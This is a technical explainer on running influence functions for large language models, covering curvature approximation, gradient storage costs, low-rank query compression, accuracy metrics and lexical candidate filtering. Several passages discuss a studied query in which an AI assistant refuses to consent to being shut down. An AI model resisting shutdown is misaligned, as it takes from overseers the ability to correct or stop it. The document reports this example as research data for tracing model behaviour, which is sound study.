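# Running influence functions on language models with billions of parameters: compression, storage, search and cost

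## What an influence query computes and where the cost lies

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace what a machine-learning model does back to the examples it learned from. Influence functions are one family of methods for this. They estimate, without retraining the model, how adding or removing one training example would change its output. Frank Hampel developed the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017.

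Before 2023, the largest model on which anyone had tried influence functions had 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked a software library for such calculations on models with 110 billion, using four GPUs. The formula hardly changed over this period, and most of the work went into reducing the computing resources needed to apply it.

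### The influence score

An influence query starts from something a language model wrote, usually a prompt together with its completion. For example, one query in Grosse and colleagues' study uses the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". The aim is to rank training sequences by how much each one raised the probability of the completion. In that study, each sequence is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

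The ranking needs two gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which some quantity changes as that weight changes. The query gradient, $g_q$, belongs to the model's loss on the completion, which is minus the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. The training gradient, $g_z$, belongs to the loss on one training sequence $z$. The influence score combines them:

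$$s(z) = g_q^{\top}\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,g_z$$

Here $G$ is the curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the training loss bends in each direction of weight space, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive damping constant. A positive score means that adding another copy of $z$ to the training data would make the completion more likely.

To derive the formula, suppose the training loss gives sequence $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best-fitting parameters then shift by about $-G^{-1}g_z\,\epsilon$. This shift lowers the loss on $z$ and is larger in directions where the rest of the data constrains the model less. Multiplying it by $g_q$ gives the change in the query's loss. Adding one copy of $z$ to a training set of $N$ sequences corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, which is the same for every $z$ and so doesn't affect the ranking. Grosse and colleagues report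 scores on a scale where 1 means that the added copy raises the completion's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Among the queries whose score distributions they plotted, values above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1, and typical completions were influenced slightly by a great many sequences.

In the textbook version, the curvature matrix is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This assumes that the model is exactly at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Language models do not meet this assumption, because their developers stop training early and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Their Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, so its inverse may not exist or may be meaningless. Work on large models therefore uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative eigenvalues, and adds damping so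 that none of them is zero.

Multiplying a gradient by $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is called preconditioning. It divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of $G$ by that eigenvector's eigenvalue plus the damping term $\lambda$. Without damping, components along nearly flat directions would be divided by almost zero, and their noise could swamp the score. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that once each component is measured relative to its typical size, a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ enters the score with weight $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction of eigenvalue 100 keeps 99% of its weight, one of eigenvalue 1 keeps half, and one of eigenvalue 0.01 keeps about 1%. Damping therefore acts as a soft cut-off on the flat directions, which Choe and colleagues take as a reason to think that one can discard most directions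 outright, as compression by projection does.

When Grosse and colleagues skipped the curvature matrix and compared raw gradients on a model of 810 million parameters, the top-ranked sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query. When they used the matrix to precondition the gradients, the top-ranked sequences shared obvious wording with the query.

### Preconditioning cheaply, and in the right order

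For a model with 8 billion weights, the full curvature matrix would have 64 billion billion entries, so nobody builds it. Earlier methods used an iterative solver such as LiSSA, which gradually refines an estimate of the preconditioned gradient. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and every new query needs its own run.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) removed most of that computation. It treats each layer separately. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, it stores an $M\times M$ and a $P\times P$ matrix of eigenvectors, plus one corrected eigenvalue for each weight. Fitting these factors takes a lot of computation and additional memory, but it happens once per model. Preconditioning a gradient then means rotating it with the two eigenvector matrices, dividing each entry by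 its eigenvalue plus the damping, and rotating back. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when answering several queries.

The order of multiplication also affects the amount of computation. Preconditioning the query gradient and then taking its dot product with each training gradient gives the same result as preconditioning every training gradient and taking dot products with the raw query gradient. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, however, EK-FAC preconditioning takes about 16,000 times as many multiplications as a dot product. For one query and a million training sequences, both orders need a million dot products, but preconditioning the query gradient takes one preconditioning instead of a million. Grosse and colleagues count this freedom to choose the order among the main computational advantages of influence functions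 over retraining, which needs a separate training run for every changed dataset.

### The training gradients

Once preconditioning takes little compute, the training gradients account for nearly all of the remaining compute. An influence query requires a separate gradient for each training example, whereas the optimiser in ordinary training uses only their sum over a batch. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights.

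In half precision, each number takes two bytes, so one training gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, the figure given in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). In full precision, it takes 32 gigabytes. A million half-precision gradients take 16 petabytes. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) gives a figure of 140 terabytes for 10,000 examples on a 7-billion-parameter model.

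Heo and colleagues also list exact sizes for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their figures are slightly below two bytes per parameter because they count the attention and feed-forward layers but leave out the embeddings. The last column shows their figures multiplied by a million.

| Model | One training gradient | A million training gradients |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1 GB | 2.1 PB |
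| OLMo 2 7B | 13.0 GB | 13 PB |
| OLMo 2 13B | 25.4 GB | 25 PB |
| OLMo 2 32B | 62.4 GB | 62 PB |

A million sequences is also a modest number. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages, whose raw training gradients would fill almost six exabytes.

These storage requirements can be reduced somewhat because gradients have structure. For a linear layer, the gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token, of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Liu and colleagues point out that storing those two factors preserves the gradient exactly and takes less space when the sequence is short and the layer is wide. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the factors take a quarter of the space of the full gradient at 512 tokens and the same space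 at 2,048. A saving of about a factor of four would reduce 16 petabytes to four, which is still far too much to keep.

Computing the training gradients is also expensive. Each one takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, so computing them for a whole corpus takes roughly as much compute as one epoch of training. Choe and colleagues estimate that this often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model. Grosse and colleagues likewise estimate that searching the entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, which is millions of dollars. A naive implementation would incur that cost again for every query.

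The computation is more practical for smaller candidate sets. Heo and colleagues measured about 0.1 seconds per example for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on a single NVIDIA B200 GPU, including the time to compress and save each gradient. Their examples averaged about 500 tokens. At that rate, a million sequences take about 28 hours, and a hundred queries run one after another, with a fresh pass for each, would take almost four months.

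### Recompute or store

Training gradients don't have to be recomputed for each query, because each one depends only on its training sequence and the model's current weights. There are two ways to exploit this.

One approach is to recompute the training gradients but share that work across many queries. The engineer collects the queries, preconditions their gradients, and runs the candidate sequences through the model once. While each training gradient is in memory, the program takes its dot product with every query gradient, records the scores and discards the training gradient. It writes almost nothing to disk. Grosse and colleagues chose this approach partly because they found that loading a full gradient from disk was slower than recomputing it. The query gradients must all fit in memory, and each is as large as the model, so Grosse and colleagues compress them.

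The other way is to compress each training gradient once, to a few kilobytes or megabytes, and store it. Answering a new query then requires only computing its gradient and scanning the stored ones. Choe and colleagues observe that this turns an influence query into a vector similarity search, for which good software already exists. The difficulty, as Heo and colleagues point out, is that whoever builds the index has to decide what to keep before knowing the queries. In a shared pass, the queries are known in advance, and the program can keep each training gradient exact until discarding it.

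With a shared pass, any query that arrives later requires another full pass. Chang and colleagues give this as their reason for storing projected gradients. For the 7-billion-parameter model above, ten batches of queries arriving over a month would take ten passes over a million sequences, about 280 GPU-hours in total, while an index would take one pass and ten scans. However, an index is less accurate, uses disk space and takes time to read. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that loading the stored gradients took 96% of the query time in one such system. An index is also computed from one set of weights, so further fine-tuning makes it out of date.

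*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that offers both routes as separate commands. The paper recommends a stored index when there are many queries. For queries fixed in advance, the streaming command handles training sets of any size with little storage and no lossy compression. Narrowing the candidates first reduces the computation for either route.

### Measures of accuracy

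Measuring how far a shortcut changes the answer requires a standard to compare it with. The obvious standard is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without one sequence and measures how its output on the query changes, but this takes too much compute for a large language model. It is a doubtful standard even where it is possible. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that random variation between training runs can mask the effect of a single example, and that removing examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. Studies of large models rely on four substitutes.

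The linear datamodeling score (LDS) comes from *TRAK* (2023). The experimenter draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, each perhaps half of it, retrains the model on every subset, and records the log-probability $y_q(S_r)$ that each retrained model gives to the query's completion. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the influence scores of the sequences in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes,

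$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}\Big(\sum_{z\in S_r}s(z),\;\; y_q(S_r)\Big)\quad\text{over } r=1,\dots,M,$$

averaged over queries. A score of 1 means perfect ordering and 0 means none. The size of the subsets seems to matter little: for an image classifier, *TRAK* reports closely correlated scores with subsets of 50% and 75%.

LDS is the only one of the four that involves retraining on different data, which confines it to small models. It tests sums over large groups, so a method can do well on it and still misrank individual sequences. It also ignores magnitudes because, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes, a rank correlation stays the same under any increasing transformation of the predictions.

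Randomness in training lowers the measured correlation further. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that when results are averaged over $R$ training runs per subset, this noise multiplies the correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/R}$, where $\nu$ is the ratio of the variance due to training randomness to the variance due to the choice of data. (The derivation is for the Pearson correlation, but the rank version behaves much the same.) They estimate $\nu$ at 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, and at 3.43 for an image classifier. With one run per subset, even a flawless method would score only about 0.85 on the language model and 0.48 on the classifier. With five runs, these ceilings rise to 0.96 and 0.77. LDS values from papers that use different numbers of runs are therefore not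 directly comparable.

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. EK-FAC influence scores with uncompressed gradients reached an LDS of 0.257, and TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, which compresses the gradients, reached 0.184. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run and needs far more computation, reached 0.983. Since MAGIC could predict the same retrained models almost perfectly, noise cannot explain EK-FAC's low score (the library's training procedure is deterministic, which should help keep noise low). Most of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC must come from the influence formula and its approximations, before any compression.

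For models too large to retrain, Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved sequence, with the original training settings, and measure the change in the probability of the query's target text. The score averages this change over the ten top-ranked sequences for each query and then over queries. The test intervenes on the full-sized model and takes little compute. But it covers only the top of the ranking, and it measures only the effect of seeing a sequence once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of first seeing it. It also closely resembles the method it tests, because to first order a small training step changes the target's log-probability by a dot product of the two gradients, rescaled by the optimiser. A good tail-patch score is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if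 the sequence had never been in the corpus.

A sequence can also have a large effect on the model without containing what a reader would look for. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on GPT-2-type models trained with and without the sentences that contain a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

A third test is agreement with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF starts from the trained model and gives the weights that would result from fitting one sequence a little more closely, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions on the rest of the data and another for moving far from the current weights. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* after finding that influence scores for neural networks often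 match leave-one-out retraining poorly but match the PBRF well. Most of the mismatch arose because retraining measures something different. It starts from fresh random weights, has no damping to keep the model near its current weights, and carries on training a model that had not finished. Errors in the calculation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Agreement with the PBRF therefore shows that an algorithm computes its own formula correctly, but not that the formula predicts the effect of training on different data. Grosse and colleagues, who validated EK-FAC this way on models of up to 810 million parameters, explicitly leave that question open.

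The last measure is rank agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC, which Heo and colleagues use on models of up to 32 billion parameters. They rank 1,000 candidate sequences for each of 100 queries, once with full gradients and once with compressed ones. Spearman correlation compares the two rankings over the whole list. NDCG@20 counts how many of the reference's top 20 appear in the compressed method's top 20, with more credit for those placed higher, and equals 1 when the two sets coincide. Rank agreement isolates the error from compression and needs no retraining, and on GPT-2 it rose and fell with LDS. However, the EK-FAC reference itself reached only 0.257 in Quirke and colleagues' retraining test, so a compressed method can agree with it perfectly and still be mediocre at predicting the effects of retraining.

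## Compressing query gradients so that many queries share one pass

Grosse and colleagues call the shared pass query batching. Memory can hold only a handful of a large model's full-sized gradients, so they compress the query gradients and leave the training gradients exact. A study has perhaps a hundred queries but millions of training sequences, so a compression step that is practical for each query would be too slow to run on every training sequence.

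### The procedure

The calculation has five steps:

1. Fit the EK-FAC factors, once per model.
2. Compute the gradient of one query's completion. Grosse and colleagues use only the weights of the feed-forward layers, which make up most of the model, and treat the attention layers and embeddings as fixed.
3. Precondition this gradient with EK-FAC.
4. Replace the gradient of each weight matrix by a rank-32 approximation, keep that in memory, discard the full gradient, and go back to step 2 for the next query.
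5. Run the candidate sequences through the model, take the inner product of each training gradient with every stored query gradient, and add up the results over the layers.

The program never needs more than one full-sized query gradient at a time. Its output is a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each query. For 100 queries and 10 million sequences, the table takes about 4 gigabytes in full precision, less than one gradient of a large model. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their analyses.

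*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives timings that show how much sharing saves. It applies the same procedure to image generators, the largest of which trains on 50,000 images. For a model of 38 million parameters on one GPU, computing the gradients of 200 queries took 72 seconds, and the pass over 50,000 training images took 5 hours and 43 minutes. Repeating that pass for each query would have taken almost seven weeks. (Fitting the curvature matrix took another 35 hours, but that happens only once.)

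### Why a query gradient has low rank to begin with

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products (a column multiplied by a row) that add up to it. A low-rank matrix takes little space because one can store those columns and rows instead of every entry.

Like a training gradient, a query gradient is a sum of outer products in each linear layer, one for each token. If $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output, a query of $T$ tokens has the gradient

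$$X=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

Its rank therefore cannot exceed $T$. The query about the first President of the United States has roughly a dozen tokens, so its gradient has rank at most about a dozen, even in a layer with thousands of inputs and outputs. At this stage, one could store the gradient compactly without losing information.

Preconditioning removes this guarantee. The rotations in EK-FAC leave the rank alone, but dividing every entry by its own damped eigenvalue usually doesn't. For example, a matrix of ones has rank 1, but dividing it entry by entry can give a matrix of rank 2:

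$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\oslash\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

K-FAC, the simpler method that EK-FAC corrects, would not cause this problem if it were used without damping. It takes each eigenvalue to be the product of one number for the row and one for the column, so dividing by the eigenvalues only rescales whole rows and columns, and the rank stays the same. EK-FAC fits each eigenvalue separately, so the eigenvalues are no longer products of this kind. Adding a damping constant to every K-FAC eigenvalue has the same effect.

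Grosse and colleagues found empirically that the preconditioned matrices nevertheless compress well. This is probably because the division is still close to a rescaling over most of the matrix. Eigenvalues far above the damping constant roughly follow K-FAC's pattern of products, and where the eigenvalues are far below it, the program divides by nearly the same constant everywhere. Any large new components would then come mainly from the region in between and from places where the corrected eigenvalues differ greatly from the products.

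The program compresses a matrix with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of outer products in order of size, and keeps the first 32. No other rank-32 matrix has a smaller sum of squared errors over all entries. But how much an error affects the influence score depends on how large the training gradients are in its direction. Preconditioning enlarges the query gradient in the flat directions, where training gradients tend to be small, so the SVD may use some of its 32 components on parts that contribute little to any score. A useful test therefore compares the final scores, not just the matrices.

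SVD compression worked less well in the diffusion study, where the gradient doesn't start out with low rank. An image generator's loss is an average over many random noise samples and noise levels, each with its own forward pass, so a query's gradient is a sum of far more outer products. Compressing the query gradients with SVD changed the order in which their scores ranked the training images, compared with uncompressed gradients. Storing each number in 8 bits barely changed the order, and the study used this method for all its experiments. But 8-bit storage still takes one byte per weight. The study's 200 query gradients fitted into 7.7 gigabytes because the model was small, whereas 200 for a model with 8 billion weights would take 1.6 terabytes.

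### The inner product, with an example

Let $U$ and $V$ be the two thin matrices that hold the compressed query gradient of one layer, so that the preconditioned gradient is approximately $UV^{\top}$. For a layer with $P$ outputs, $M$ inputs and rank $r$, $U$ has $P$ rows and $r$ columns, and $V$ has $M$ rows and $r$ columns. If $g_t$ and $a_t$ now belong to a training sequence of $T$ tokens, the layer contributes

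$$\Big\langle UV^{\top},\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t a_t^{\top}\Big\rangle=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U^{\top}g_t\big)^{\top}\big(V^{\top}a_t\big)$$

to the score. For each token, the program shortens the output gradient to $r$ numbers, shortens the input to $r$ numbers, and multiplies the two short vectors together. It never has to build the full gradient of either the query or the training sequence. The only approximation is the one already made in compressing the query.

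The gradient of a 4,096 × 16,384 feed-forward matrix has about 67.1 million entries. The two factors of a rank-32 approximation have 32 × (4,096 + 16,384) = 655,360 entries, about a hundredth as many. In half precision, the full gradient takes 134 megabytes and the factors take 1.3.

A model with 64 matrices of this size has 4.3 billion feed-forward weights. One hundred full query gradients would take 859 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold. At rank 32, they take 8.4 gigabytes and can fit on a single GPU alongside the model.

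For this matrix, compute also limits the benefit of sharing a pass. With a training sequence of 512 tokens, the forward pass through the layer and the backward pass to its inputs take about 69 billion multiplications. An inner product with one compressed query takes about 0.34 billion, or half a percent of that. Scoring 100 queries together takes about 102 billion multiplications, roughly one billion per query, compared with 69 billion for a query on its own. At about 200 queries, the inner products take as much compute as the gradients. Beyond that point, adding queries reduces the compute per query only slightly, even if memory allows more.

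The factored formula isn't always the fastest. Liu and colleagues use the same identity for uncompressed gradients, where the work grows with the number of tokens in the query multiplied by the number in the training sequence. (A rank-32 query takes as much work as an uncompressed query of 32 tokens.) The alternative is to build the full training gradient once and then take ordinary dot products, which is faster for long sequences and large batches of queries. For each layer, their library estimates how many operations each method needs and uses the one that needs fewer. Both methods give the same answer, but full dot products need full-sized query gradients, which brings back the memory problem.

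### The test on 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues tested the compression on their largest model by computing influence scores for several queries with both full-rank and compressed query gradients. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores at different compression ranks, and describe the error at rank 32 as negligible.

One of the test queries was a conversation in which a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down and the assistant refuses. The prompt and completion together have more than 80 words, so the raw gradient can have a rank well above 32. The compressed and full-rank scores were still highly correlated, so the agreement is not limited to queries with fewer tokens than the approximation has components.

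However, this test measures only the error from compressing the query and treats the EK-FAC scores as correct. Pearson correlation also summarises agreement over all the scored sequences, while most readers of an influence study look only at the top few.

### A second test, with more approximations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used query batching to study how language models learn to reason. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 100 queries for each model: 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions, and 20 controls that looked similar but required neither reasoning nor recall.

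Ruis and colleagues added two approximations to the original method. The first was a faster, randomised SVD, which multiplies the matrix by a small set of random vectors to find the directions in which the matrix is largest, then decomposes only the much smaller matrix within those directions. The second was to split each layer's EK-FAC matrices into blocks before computing their eigenvectors, which saves memory. They used two blocks for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for the larger one. Grosse and colleagues had also split the matrices into blocks for their largest models.

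To check these shortcuts, they fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text. They then scored its 4,656 training passages against 32 validation passages, first with the full EK-FAC method and then adding one approximation at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the full method, averaged over the 32 queries.

| Approximations | Correlation with full EK-FAC scores |
|---|---|
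| Exact SVD of the query gradients | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Randomised SVD of the query gradients | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Randomised SVD and two blocks per layer | 0.95 ± 0.00 |
| Randomised SVD and four blocks per layer | 0.93 ± 0.00 |

The randomised algorithm made no measurable difference, so there is little reason to use the exact one. Most of the loss came from low-rank compression, which lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.96. Using two blocks lowered it further to 0.95, and using four lowered it to 0.93. With all the approximations used for the 35-billion-parameter model, a straight-line fit between the two sets of scores leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained.

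A correlation of 0.96 is good, but the error is hard to call negligible. The difference from the 52-billion-parameter result may come from the queries. Ruis and colleagues tested on passages of Wikipedia text, which are probably much longer than a typical question and answer. A longer query's gradient is a sum of more outer products, so it should lose more at a fixed rank. If so, the table somewhat overstates the error for their actual questions, many of which were one line long with a short worked answer. But the test model is about 280 times smaller than the larger of the two models in the study, and the table doesn't measure how the error changes over that range.

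### The order of the top few

A high correlation over all candidates does not guarantee that the same sequences rank highest. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, they would share only about two thirds of their top 1%.

Real influence scores should do better than this because their heavy-tailed distribution spreads out the highest scores. Ruis and colleagues ran their own uncompressed code and Kronfluence, a public library for EK-FAC influence functions, on the same GPT-2 model. Although both implement the same method and their scores had a correlation of 0.993, on average only 46.7 of the top 50 passages were the same. The paper doesn't estimate this overlap for compressed scores, but with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, more of the top 50 should change.

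Grosse and colleagues found that the top 500 scores from a scan of 5 million sequences follow a power law for most queries. When the tail is as steep as the one they fitted for the shutdown query, the highest score is typically at least a third higher than the second, but the twentieth is only 2% to 4% higher than the twenty-first. An error of a few percent in each score would therefore usually leave the top sequence in first place but reorder the lower half of a top-20 list.

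How much this matters depends on the conclusion. One of Ruis and colleagues' main findings is that a document's influence on one reasoning question often predicts its influence on another question of the same type. They based this on correlations over all 5 million documents, and independent compression errors would weaken such correlations, not create them. Another finding comes from reading the top 500 documents for each query, or the top 0.01% of the ranking. These documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual queries on the smaller model and 30% on the larger one. In the GPT-2 test, the top 0.01% of 4,656 passages would be less than one passage, so the table of correlations provides almost no evidence about that part of the ranking.

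After the shared pass, one could rescore the top 500 sequences for each query with the full query gradient, one query at a time. For 100 queries, this would mean computing at most 50,000 extra training gradients, or 1% of the 5 million already computed. Rescoring would correct the order within each shortlist, but it could not recover a sequence that compression had pushed off the list.

### Fixing the queries in advance

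The larger limitation is that the researcher has to choose the queries before the pass begins, which led Chang and colleagues to store projected gradients instead. Ruis and colleagues could run only one pass over their sample, and they give memory as the reason they could not go beyond about 80 questions. Influence results often suggest follow-up questions, and answering them takes another pass over all 5 million documents.

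Queries that share a pass also share the same candidates. This makes the queries easy to compare, and the correlations between reasoning questions depend on it. But a random sample of a large corpus may contain few of the sentences that matter for a rare fact. Sindlinger and colleagues, who adopted Ruis and colleagues' idea of scoring a sample, ran into this problem when they traced individual facts. They drew one base sample of 5 million sentences for all the facts and added the sentences relevant to each fact. This works only if one can identify the relevant sentences beforehand, which they could do because they had designed their experiment around known facts.

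### Averaging queries instead of compressing them

When a researcher cares about a general ability more than about single outputs, there is a way to reduce the number of queries without any approximation. The influence score is linear in the query gradient, so the average score of a training sequence over $n$ queries equals its score for the averaged query gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{q_i}^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{q_i}\Big)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$$

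Hundreds of queries then take up the memory of one. The price is that nobody can tell afterwards which of them a sequence influenced.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined 5,826 queries into one gradient for each of 15 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Each query was a minimal pair, consisting of a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. For each phenomenon, they averaged a loss over 307 to 462 pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the model got wrong or only narrowly right, and took the gradient of that average. They therefore needed 15 query gradients for each of their five models instead of 5,826. The models were small, at about 67 million parameters, and the corpus had 2.4 million sentences.

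They then checked the scores by retraining. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, trained the model again from scratch, and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs. For every phenomenon and all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. This is better evidence than agreement between two sets of scores, because it measures the effect of changing the data. But the removed sentences made up 2.5% of the corpus, and which sentences fall in a group that large depends little on the exact order at the top of the ranking.

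Current software supports both approaches. According to Bergson's *Gradient Collection* guide, the library's streaming command can score queries individually or combine them into a mean or a sum. Kronfluence offers low-rank compression, and *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports using it at rank 4 to score worked solutions as training material for smaller models. At that rank, storing the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix takes 81,920 numbers. The study then averaged each solution's scores over the evaluation set, so averaging the query gradients first would have given the same quantity without the error from compressing each query.

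However, averaging and low-rank compression do not combine well. A raw gradient's rank is at most the total number of tokens in its queries. A few hundred minimal pairs contain thousands of tokens, more than the width of many layers, so this limit no longer guarantees a low rank. An averaged query may therefore need a much higher rank than 32, as the image generators' gradients apparently did. Since there is only one averaged query, it is usually simplest to keep it at full size.

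## Narrowing the candidates with lexical search

Most sequences in a random sample of training data are unrelated to the query, but a shared pass still computes a gradient for each one. Grosse and colleagues first tried to avoid this work with a text search. They ranked the training data by how many unusual words each sequence shares with the query, and computed influence scores only for the best matches. Search engines often divide their work this way. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019), for example, uses a fast word-matching formula to pick the candidates, then reorders them with a language model, which needs far more compute per document.

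### Scoring a sequence by its words

The formula belongs to a family called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". These formulas give a document credit for each query word it contains, and more credit for a rare word than for a common one. BM25, a widely used version, is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(t,D)}{f(t,D)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|D|/\bar L\big)}$$

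Here $f(t,D)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in document $D$, $|D|$ is the document's length, $\bar L$ is the average document length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. Each additional occurrence of a word increases the fraction by less. With $k_1=1.5$ and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the multiplier always stays below 2.5. The constant $b$ sets how strongly the formula penalises long documents.

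Grosse and colleagues used a simpler variant. They replaced the count $f(t,D)$ with a value $e$ that is 1 if the token appears in the sequence and 0 if it does not, and they dropped the length correction, which would make no difference when every sequence has 512 tokens. The fraction becomes $(k_1+1)e/(k_1+e)$, which equals 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent. Their setting of $k_1=1.5$ therefore has no effect, and the score is the sum of the weights of the query tokens that the sequence contains:

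$$\mathrm{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q,\;t\in D}\mathrm{IDF}(t),\qquad \mathrm{IDF}(t)=\log\Big(\frac{C-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}+1\Big)$$

$C$ is the number of sequences in the corpus and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. The weight simplifies to $\log\frac{C+1}{n_t+0.5}$, so it is close to zero for a token found almost everywhere and grows as the token becomes rarer. (The paper describes the sum as running over the tokens of the candidate sequence. Every token would then be present by definition and the query would drop out of the formula, so the sum must be meant to run over the query.)

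As an example, take the query "the robot refused to shut down", an invented corpus of a million sequences, and two short documents:

- A: "The factory had to shut down after the flood."
- B: "The machine begged its crew to let it live."

| Token | Sequences containing it | IDF | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 950,000 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| robot | 5,000 | 5.30 | no | no |
| refused | 20,000 | 3.91 | no | no |
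| to | 880,000 | 0.13 | yes | yes |
| shut | 30,000 | 3.51 | yes | no |
| down | 200,000 | 1.61 | yes | no |
| **Score** | | | **5.30** | **0.18** |

Document A scores about thirty times higher than Document B, almost entirely because it contains "shut" and "down". It also contains "the" twice, but the second occurrence adds nothing to its score. Document B is much closer to the query in meaning, but only "the" and "to" count toward its score.

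### From the ranking to the influence scores

As *Retrieving Examples from Memory for Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation* (2024) explains, an inverted index lists, for each word, the texts that contain it, so a program scores only the texts listed for the query's words instead of comparing the query with every document. Building the index requires no neural network. The index depends only on the text, so one index can serve every model trained on the same corpus.

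Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query, computed their training gradients, and took the dot product of each with the preconditioned query gradient. At the speed Heo and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, computing 10,000 gradients takes about 17 minutes on one GPU, and computing 10 million takes almost 12 days. The query gradient can stay at full size because the program handles one query at a time.

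The saving shrinks as the number of queries grows, because each query has its own candidates. A hundred queries need up to a million gradients, a tenth of what a shared pass over 10 million sequences needs. At a thousand queries, the two methods need about the same number. Still, with any number of queries, the filter has the advantage of searching the whole corpus. A text search for an unusual name should find the few documents that mention it, which a random sample may leave out.

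### Sequences the filter misses

Grosse and colleagues scored unfiltered training data on models of two sizes for the shutdown query, in which the AI assistant says it enjoys living and learning. On the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little or no connection to its meaning. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few tokens with the query but had similar themes. The top one was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal asks the crew to stay, and the second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

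A word filter suits the smaller model far better than the larger one. It would also hide some of the difference between them, because both models would receive the same 10,000 candidates, all chosen for shared wording. Research on how influence changes with scale therefore needs unfiltered data, as does research on influence between languages. When Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query, the English sequences that most influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations for the smallest model, but more influence as model size increased. A word filter given the translated query would have discarded nearly all of those sequences.

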